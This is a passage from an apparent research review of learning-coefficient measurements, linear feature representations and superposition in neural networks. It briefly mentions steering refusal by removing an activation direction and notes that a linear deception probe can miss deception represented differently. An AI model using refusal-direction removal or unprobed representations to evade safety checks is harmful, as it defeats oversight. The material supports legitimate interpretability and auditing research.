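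Murfet separated two questions in the discussion. One is how a model with more parameters than it seems to need could generalise at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from some technical conditions and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and he conceded that the theory has no answer yet. In Watanabe's theory, the expected loss on new data is roughly

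G ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution itself and ν is another quantity from the theory, called the singular fluctuation. So the theory reduces the unanswered question to why networks trained on natural data have low values of λ, which nobody has explained. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory had led readers to think it said more about generalisation than it does.

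An auditor can't treat a low LLC as a sign that a model is safe, because even if low LLCs are associated with simple functions, a simple function can be an unsafe shortcut. Murfet thinks the theory is valuable at present because it helps researchers understand phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training, and Skalse agrees that it may well be useful for this.

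## What learning-coefficient measurements have found in networks

LLC estimates can help interpretability researchers if changes in the estimate coincide with changes in a network's mechanisms. They would help most if they revealed unknown mechanisms, predicted changes, and worked on large models. Most of the evidence so far comes from Timaeus and its collaborators, and much of it concerns one small language model.

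### Stages in the training of two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two layers, 16 attention heads, no multilayer perceptrons and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression. Each input was a list of pairs (x, y) in which y = t·x plus noise, with coefficients t that changed from list to list. The model had to predict the next y from the earlier pairs.

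The team divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. The idea comes from the Bayesian theory, in which a learner settles near one solution before moving to another. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the cutoff for "close to zero", but once researchers choose these, a program can find the boundaries without any information about what the model has learned.

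They then looked for changes in the language model with measurements that don't involve the LLC:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common runs of three or four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, and the LLC falls |
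| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model begins to learn in context |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The team found no significant change |

Some of these matches are quite precise. For example, removing token position information had almost no effect on the loss until the end of the first stage, but raised it after that. The language model's loss curve doesn't clearly show the boundaries between stages.

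The regression model also had five stages. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer zero every time, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the earlier pairs. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The loss curve clearly shows the ends of these two stages but not the next two boundaries, at steps 126,000 and 320,000. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 the LLC fell, and the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which left other weights free to vary and may explain part of the fall in the LLC. An auditor would want to know about the lost robustness, but could also find it by testing the finished model on large inputs.

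The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared in all five training runs that the team tried. Two standard measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model. However, the team identified the stages first and then looked for changes that matched them. With enough measurements, someone could find a change in almost any stretch of early training, so the match would be more convincing if the team had fixed the list of changes to look for beforehand. They also sampled at a much higher temperature than the theory recommends. For the language model, the multiplier nβ was about 22, while the recommended value for a million examples is about 72,000, so the estimates describe the loss landscape at a coarse scale.

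The word "drives" in the title implies causation, which the experiments did not establish. Hoogland and colleagues write that future work should look for a causal connection, and they dropped the word from the title of the version published in 2025. They also cannot fully explain why the LLC sometimes falls, since the Bayesian transitions that motivated the method go from a lower LLC to a higher one.

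### The learning coefficient of a single head

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured parts of the same language model separately. The sampler varies one attention head's weights and keeps all other weights at their checkpoint values. They can also measure the loss on any data they choose, such as computer code. They call the result a refined LLC.

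The team sorted the heads into types by their behaviour at the end of training. Some attended to the previous token, some to the current one, and some performed induction. The team called the rest multigram heads, because they mostly help predict multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent. A standard clustering method, given only the heads' LLC curves over training, grouped them the same way. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower LLC followed simpler rules such as induction.

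Refined LLCs also led to a successful prediction. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. The team inferred that this head specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. They then ablated each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. The examples most affected by ablating the head with the higher code LLC contained more punctuation and special characters.

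Their main discovery was a multigram circuit that connects the two layers. They suspected that heads in different layers start to cooperate on complex multigrams around the time the previous-token heads develop, and that this displaces simpler multigrams learned earlier. To check, they measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler multigrams. The LLC of the first-layer multigram heads dropped. This was surprising because ablation suggested that these heads were mainly predicting multigrams throughout training.

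Ablations at different checkpoints suggested an explanation. At the end of training, ablating one of these first-layer heads affected predictions of closing brackets, as did ablating a second-layer head that matches brackets. At step 8,500, the first-layer head had handled other multigrams. The team then used path patching, which changes a head's output only in the input to another chosen head, and found that the second-layer head came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the expected time.

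Someone with only the finished model could probably have found part of this circuit. Ablating the heads in that model shows that both affect its handling of brackets, and path patching shows that one relies on the other. But an analyst would first have to think to study nested brackets, while the refined LLCs pointed to the first-layer heads before anyone had mentioned brackets. The final weights also couldn't show that these heads had switched from simpler multigrams to a supporting role. Wang and colleagues add that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from final LLC values alone. A fairer comparison would give a second team only the final weights and the same amount of time.

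### How heads respond to small changes in the data

A refined LLC gives one number for a head and a whole collection of text. A susceptibility gives one for a head and a single token in its context. Let ℓ be the loss on that token, L the average loss on all the data, and φ the rise in average loss from changing only that head's weights. The researcher samples weights near a checkpoint, as for the LLC, and computes

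χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

This covariance describes a response to new data. Suppose a developer replaces a small fraction ε of the training data with copies of that one token and its context. The average loss becomes L + ε(ℓ − L). For a learner that samples weights in proportion to exp(−nβL), the average of φ then changes at the rate

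d⟨φ⟩/dε = −nβ Cov[φ, ℓ − L] = nβχ

Researchers can estimate how each head would respond to the change without retraining the model. In the sequence A B C A B C, changes to an induction head that make the last C less likely usually also raise the average loss. This makes χ negative, and researchers say the head "expresses" this continuation. A positive χ suggests that the head suppresses it.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this use of susceptibilities in *Structural Inference*. As a check against a known answer, they used it to pick out the heads of the induction circuit in four training runs of the 3-million-weight model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the method to look for unknown structure in the same model. They described each token in context by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the results with UMAP, a program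 that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbours together.

At step 900, one direction accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation, separating tokens that most heads express from tokens that most heads suppress. It still accounted for 95.2 per cent at the end of training, so the other patterns in the pictures reflect only a small share of the variation. As the induction circuit formed, repeated phrases moved away from other tokens. Spaces and line breaks split off into a "spacing fin", which the study links to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spacing tokens. The pictures looked similar in all four training runs.

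The spacing fin is a new finding, but it is visible in the picture of the finished model. Computing a susceptibility requires only one set of weights, so the fin could have been found without the earlier checkpoints, which showed when it formed.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a finished model, the version of Pythia with 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. Then they searched for groups with many internal links and few to other tokens, and found 510 clusters that they could interpret. One contains words that open a sentence, such as "Finally", another contains the exponent 2 in algebra, and a third contains the commas in lists of email addresses.

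The theory behind the clusters ties them to patterns in the training data:

χ(xy) = Σ s(xy) χₚ − χ̄

Here xy is a context x followed by a token y, and the sum runs over patterns p in the data. The number s(xy) measures how far a pattern accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. χₚ is the model's response to that pattern, and χ̄ is a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar susceptibilities. If two differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned, χₚ is near zero and the model doesn't separate them. Nobody can calculate the patterns for real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. The explanation of any particular cluster therefore remains a hypothesis.

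Half of the clusters matched a feature from SAEs trained on a different Pythia model, with 70 million weights. The other half could be mistakes or structure that the SAEs missed. It is hard to tell which, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their features. Gordon and colleagues also found that clusters from the small model held together in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights.

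### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network's structure, researchers can also start from the structure they want and work out the change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. For small changes the relation is approximately linear:

Δμ ≈ X Δh

where Δh lists the changes in how heavily training weighs each kind of data, Δμ lists the resulting changes in the measured quantities, and X is a table of susceptibilities. Solving for Δh gives the data to add or remove. There are usually far more kinds of data than measured quantities, so many solutions exist and it makes sense to prefer a small one.

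Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a small language model, and could speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit. In a second experiment, a network had to decide whether brackets were balanced, a task that two algorithms could solve. Two algorithms can agree on every training example if, for instance, each unbalanced string also has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet changed the data to raise the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the algorithm they didn't want, which favoured the other one.

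The free-energy formula shows why this could work. If both solutions have the same loss, raising the LLC of one by 1 adds log n to its free energy, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, an idealised Bayesian learner's odds of choosing that solution would fall by a factor of 10,000. Networks trained by gradient descent may not respond as strongly, but the experiments suggest that they respond in the predicted direction.

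These results are the best evidence that such measurements can reveal something about how structure forms, because the researchers made a prediction, changed the training and saw the predicted effect. Later work has applied the method at a much larger scale. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to reduce bias in a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

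### Forecasting a transition

Predicting the effect of a change in the data is different from predicting an upcoming transition in an ordinary training run. The stage boundaries in the study by Hoogland and colleagues can't be used to predict such a transition, because a plateau is recognisable only after the curve has started moving again, and the smoothing at each point uses later checkpoints.

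The same study did find a possible early sign of the induction circuit. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. But the team found this by comparing the heads' weights directly, without the LLC, and they knew which heads to compare because they had already seen the finished circuit.

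Theory can sometimes predict the order of events in training without predicting their timing. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the reward that an agent misses by not acting optimally. The extended theory predicts that training will move from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. When they tested this on an agent in a gridworld, a simple artificial environment made of squares, regret fell in sharp steps while the LLC rose in steps. This supports the theory, but someone watching only the agent's regret would have seen the same transitions.

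To test forecasting properly, researchers would need to fix the method and the alarm threshold in advance, apply them during new training runs, and count both the transitions caught early and the false alarms. They should also compare the LLC with the loss and with measures of curvature that need less compute. The compute required seems manageable for small models. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the 3-million-weight model took about 200 hours on one GPU, and a version with less sampling took about two hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute required rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

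### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that the estimates closely track how far the models can be compressed, for example by storing each weight less precisely. This suggests the LLC measures a real property of large models but doesn't connect that property to particular mechanisms.

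Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for that connection in Pythia-1B. Without using LLC estimates, they identified a circuit for closing brackets through ablation, patching and probes. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. They then compared the loss landscape around each component with the effect of ablating it, at all 154 checkpoints. At the final checkpoint, ablating components with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

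Results over the course of training were also mixed. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median for the whole model, so much of the match came from a trend that all the components shared. They also counted the directions in which the loss restricts a component's weights, a quantity closer to the LLC. Changes in this count tracked ablation effects fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly inside it (0.09).

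A model with one weight w shows how this can happen. Let its loss be ½s²(w − 1)². The LLC is 1/2 for any positive s, because the loss restricts one direction. But setting w to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which can be tiny or huge depending on s. Ji and colleagues think circuit components become more important in this way, by acting more strongly along directions the loss already restricts. If so, the LLC may fail to measure much of a circuit's growth after the circuit first forms.

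They also found that the sampler, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. Within the region where predictions stayed the same, the loss was very nearly quadratic, so the LLC's main theoretical advantage over curvature, that it distinguishes degrees of flatness, made almost no difference there.

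The far-ranging sampler's estimates did partly track the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unmatched opening bracket was, and none of the more careful local measurements tracked it. But most of what the sampler's estimates added beyond curvature was a trend shared across the model, so they were a poor guide to which components had changed.

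## Why features might be directions in activation space

Linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs all treat a feature as a direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and a theory of learning that explained it would help justify all three tools. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

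### Reading, changing and adding

The usual wording, that networks represent features as directions, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Researchers use it for at least three claims. One is about reading: a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, can tell whether a feature is present. Another is about changing: adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the feature and leaves unrelated features alone. A third is about composition, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

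h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x) d₁ + ρ₂(x) d₂ + …

Here h(x) stands for the activations on input x, each d is a direction, and each ρ(x) measures how strongly the feature for that direction is present. SAEs rely on this third claim.

A linear probe can sometimes read a feature from a network's activations even when adding a fixed vector can't change that feature as intended. Suppose a network stored the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle. A linear probe could distinguish April through September from the other months, because a straight line separates the two halves of the circle. But adding the same vector to every month would not move each one to the next, because the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August.

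Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, defined reading and changing precisely enough to prove how they relate. In its last layer, a language model has a vector h(x) for the text so far and a vector u(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h(x)·u(y)), so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h(x) · (u(queen) − u(king))

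"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines gender as linearly represented in a model's output word vectors u if u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all similar differences point the same way. That shared direction then works as a probe, because its inner product with h(x), the model's vector for the text x, gives the log-odds of the female word over the male word in every such pair, up to a scale. To find a direction for changing gender, the paper compares texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which should differ only in how likely a male or female word is to follow. If the differences between their vectors h(x) share a direction, adding that direction to h(x) makes female words more likely without affecting, say, capitalisation.

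The two directions need not be the same. Suppose u(queen) − u(king) is (1, 0) and u(King) − u(king) is (1, 1). Adding the reading direction (1, 0) to h(x) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king" by 1 each. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender but none on capitalisation.

A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its directions either. Multiplying every u(y) by an invertible matrix, and every h(x) by the transpose of its inverse, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can make perpendicular directions nearly parallel. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. In those coordinates, the direction for reading a concept is the same as the direction for changing it.

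Park, Choe and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, using pairs of words that differ in each concept. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the vectors for the two words in a pair lined up with the direction estimated from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the female direction after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". Their later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extended the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

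The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than the steering result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues explain that one reason is that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The theorems also apply only to the last layer, while most experiments find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

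### Deriving linearity from word statistics

The simplest derivation concerns word embeddings, which are models that give each word a vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other. Suppose training has found vectors such that, for every word w and every neighbouring word c,

u(w) · h(c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

The right-hand side is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" gives

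(u(king) − u(queen)) · h(c) = log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

and the same holds for "man" and "woman". Now suppose that the two ratios are equal for every c. The word "her" might be nine times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also nine times as common near "woman" as near "man", while "and" is equally common near all four. Then the vector

(u(king) − u(queen)) − (u(man) − u(woman))

has a product of zero with every h(c). If the vectors h(c) span the space, only the zero vector has this property, so the two differences must be equal.

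The argument assumes that training fits the log ratios, that the ratios match for the two pairs, and that the context vectors span the space. It does not explain how training found the vectors. Linearity here comes from the data and from the model's use of inner products to make predictions.

The assumption about matching ratios does not hold exactly. The word "bee" is far more common near "queen" than near "king", but it hardly distinguishes "woman" from "man". The differences therefore agree only to the extent that such exceptions are rare or cancel out. Results on analogy tests suggest that how closely they agree varies a great deal. Lee and colleagues report that the word embedding GloVe scored 75 per cent on one set of analogies and under 30 per cent on a larger and more varied set.

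Ratios would match if separate hidden properties, such as gender and royalty, each affected the surrounding words in its own way. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that vector addition can complete analogies when weakly correlated properties of this kind drive word co-occurrence.

### What gradient descent adds

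*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to next-token prediction. In its model, every token corresponds to a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and the text so far determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The network learns one vector for each possible state of the context and one for each token. It predicts the next token from the inner products of the context vector with the token vectors, as in the last layer of a language model.

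Their first theorem covers contexts that leave a concept, such as gender, undetermined. If the odds of male to female are the same in all of these contexts, then the difference between the vectors for king and queen has the same inner product with each context vector as the difference for man and woman, or for any other such pair. The differences must therefore be equal, apart from any part that is perpendicular to all those context vectors. This alignment comes from the data, and the equal odds it requires hold if the concepts are independent. But real text easily breaks this condition, since "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and "The nurse is a" both leave gender undetermined but with different odds.

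The second part of their argument concerns contexts that determine the concept's value. If a context rules out male words, the model has to drive their probability to zero, which requires an infinitely large inner product. Gradient descent keeps increasing the inner product, though it always stays finite, and this gradually aligns the pairs.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Let the context vector be (1, 0) when the next word must be female and (−1, 0) when it must be male, and let (a, b) be the difference between the female and male words of a pair. In the simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues analyse, the pair contributes

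exp(−a) + exp(−a) = 2 exp(−a)

Gradient descent increases a indefinitely and leaves b at its starting value, because b doesn't affect the loss. Suppose one pair starts at (0, 1) and another at (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. When a reaches 3, their cosine similarity is 0.8, and when it reaches 10, it is 0.98. The differences (10, 50) and (10, −50) would have the same loss as (10, 1) and (10, −1), but a cosine similarity of −0.92. The pairs therefore align because training starts near zero and gradient descent moves only along directions that reduce the loss, not because the data or the objective requires it.

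Alignment of this kind is slow. If training time is measured as the number of steps times the step size, *a* takes about 10 units to reach 3 and about 11,000 to reach 10. The alignment also depends on some words having zero probability. If the wrong word had a probability of one in a thousand, *a* would settle near 6.9 under the ordinary loss, and the cosine similarity would settle near 0.96, which is still close to 1.

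Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences for one concept all align in the limit if the context vectors are fixed. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and they start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two context vectors also aligns with the differences for the concept. These theorems cover a small part of next-token prediction, with one concept and no deep network producing the vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) studies a related model that isn't restricted to yes-or-no concepts.

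To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them. After training, the differences for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, which rose quickly as the loss fell. Since the concepts weren't independent, the first theorem alone can't explain this. The optimisers they report are ordinary gradient methods and Adam, which all follow the gradient, so the simulations don't show what a different kind of optimiser would produce.

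They also tested LLaMA-2 on sentences from translated books. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence aligned more closely with the model's French–Spanish word direction than with directions for unrelated concepts, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations. This fits the theory's prediction about context and word vectors, but the test can't distinguish the effect of gradient descent from that of the data.

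The optimiser's influence may be limited. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them. The conditions matter because in the two-dimensional example the optimiser does determine whether pairs align. The contexts in that example never use the second coordinate, so models with identical predictions can differ in whether their pairs align.

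### Circles, rings and rare relations

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that the models compute with the whole two-dimensional structure and that no single direction is enough. This refutes the claim that every feature is one direction, but it is compatible with a broader claim that features occupy small subspaces, because a circle lies in a plane and each of its two coordinates can be a term in a sum.

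Csordás and colleagues found a case that is harder to reconcile with linear features in gated recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. These networks can store a token's position in concentric rings, like the layers of an onion. A straight line can't separate an inner ring from an outer one, so a linear probe confined to the plane of the rings would fail even though the information is there. The result may not carry over to transformers, but it shows that training by gradient descent doesn't guarantee linear features.

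Karkada and colleagues derived the circles from the data. They started from an earlier result that a word embedding's coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of a table M, whose entries are close to the log ratios in the king and queen derivation. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that M only rescales. For the months, they assumed that how often two of them occur together depends only on the time between them, so that M(i, j) = C(i − j). A wave that repeats once a year is then an eigenvector:

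Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = m cos(2πi/12)

The matching sine wave has the same multiplier m, so month j gets two coordinates proportional to cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12). These place the months on a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read the year from that curve, and its accuracy improves as it uses more of the waves.

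The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, provided the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words, such as those connected with a season, that carry the same information about the time of year. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the match with language models is an observation that the theory has not yet been shown to explain.

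Prieto and colleagues found that the same correlations between features can lead to different arrangements of their directions, depending on the network's size and training settings. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, which was also present in the raw word counts. They also ran a smaller test with twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions the features formed a circle, with six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they became perpendicular. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made arrangements that follow the correlations more common.

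Frequency in the training data may also matter, though the evidence so far is only correlational. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Merullo and colleagues tried to predict a model's representation of an object, such as Paris, from its representation of a subject, such as France, using one linear map per relation. This tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals. It failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models know both kinds of fact well.

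### What an interpreter should do differently

If linearity comes mainly from the data, a researcher can predict a feature's shape before examining the model. She would count how often the relevant words occur together, then look for a direction if the concept is a simple contrast and a plane if it is cyclic. She shouldn't expect a linear map to work for rare relations. She would need the training text or a similar collection, but no checkpoints. Her results should often carry over to other models trained on similar text, but she would need to check them again after fine-tuning on text with different correlations. She could also partly justify her account of features from the data and the objective, with little need for a theory of how weights change during training.

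If the optimiser matters more, two models trained on the same text could arrange a feature differently because of their width, weight decay or length of training, so the training settings would be part of the evidence. In the two-dimensional example, the model already gives the right words higher probability when a is 3, well before the pairs have fully aligned. A steering vector might therefore work on a late checkpoint and fail on an earlier one that predicts almost as well. Researchers could test this directly by retraining a small model with one setting changed and checking whether the directions still appear. No study of a large language model has yet separated the two explanations in this way.

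Linearity in real models is approximate, so researchers need to be specific when they claim it. Lee and colleagues recommend that they specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the claim is about what a probe can read or what the model uses. The choice of feature alone can determine how well a linear probe works. In a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent.

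Interpreters should also test each use of a direction separately. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known study in which Arditi and colleagues steered refusal with an average difference in activations. They added this vector at its full length to cause refusals, and removed the activations' component along its direction to prevent them. Both worked, but the vector's length matters only for the first, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. When the vector comes from a probe, the interpreter should measure whether adding it changes features she meant to leave alone.

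For an auditor, the main risk is a false negative. If a linear probe for deception detects nothing, the model may still represent deception as a different feature from the one she defined, in several dimensions, or in a form that no linear probe can detect. She could redefine the feature, search for a subspace, or train a nonlinear probe. A flexible probe may detect deception by combining information that the model itself never combines, so she would then have to test whether the model uses what the probe detects.

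## Why features might be sparse and share neurons

Using an SAE assumes that features are directions, that only a few are active at once, that the network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), and that a search for sparse combinations will find them. The last three assumptions are separate, because sparsity is a property of the data, superposition is a property of the network, and recovery also depends on the SAE. A network trained on sparse data may have enough dimensions for every feature, and an SAE may fail to find the features of a network that does use superposition.

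Features can share neurons even when their directions don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are therefore not enough to show superposition, though researchers often infer it from them. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a linear probe can read each feature without error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by directions instead of neurons. The features' directions must overlap, and a decoder of a stated kind must still be able to read each feature to a stated accuracy.

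### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a layer too narrow for it and then reconstruct the list. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list x into a shorter list h = Wx, and the network reconstructs x as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

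ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features that matter more.

Elhage and colleagues defend the model's assumption that features are sparse by noting that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. They tested whether sparse data lead to superposition. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

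To see why in a smaller case, suppose that two equally important features have to fit into one dimension. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1.

The network can store the first feature and drop the second, with W = (1, 0). If it always outputs zero for the dropped feature, the average squared error is p/3. It does slightly better if the bias supplies the feature's mean, p/2, as a constant guess. The cost is then the variance:

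p/3 − p²/4

Or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. This happens with probability p², so the cost is

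p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing gives a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the error from sharing is 0.0008. The error from dropping the feature is 0.0167, or 0.0160 with the best constant guess, which is still about 19 times the error from sharing.

The ReLU is essential because without it, each active feature would cause an error of its own size in the other output. The loss from sharing would then be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature with no constant guess in its place. Shi and colleagues describe the same contrast between decoders. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, while the best linear decoder recovers half. In this extreme case, a linear probe would badly underestimate how much the next layer could recover.

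The threshold also depends on importance. If the second feature is a fraction I as important as the first, sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature a tenth as important, the threshold is 0.16. These calculations compare only a few fixed settings of the weights, but Elhage and colleagues found similar boundaries when they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances. The best arrangement switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, sharing, and giving the feature its own dimension.

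Superposition can also help networks compute with features. The absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the neurons became polysemantic and the networks computed usable approximations for more features than they had neurons.

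### Evidence from larger networks

Nobody can repeat these calculations for a language model, because its true features are unknown. Researchers can only check the toy model's predictions against what they observe, and the evidence is mixed. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these layers detect more complex features, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges and so better suited to sharing neurons. But *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports the opposite trend in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers tend to store many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons dedicated to high-level features. Both findings could fit the theory if early layers of language models detect particular words and phrases, each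 of which is rare. But if the theory can explain either trend, observing one of them gives it little support.

Even so, the toy model does part of what a theory of features should do. It derives superposition from the sparsity of the data, the width of the layer and the ReLU, and it predicts when superposition will not occur. The calculation does not involve the path that training takes. It identifies the best arrangement of features, but a trained network may end up with a different one.

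### Which arrangement training reaches

Elhage and colleagues noticed that features in their networks jumped between arrangements during training, and that the loss dropped when they did. Gradient descent often failed to find the best arrangement. For one set of small networks, they trained each network a thousand times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the details for six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons, with a feature's direction at each corner, are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. They could also calculate the exact LLC of each arrangement:

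| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with the sixth feature ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

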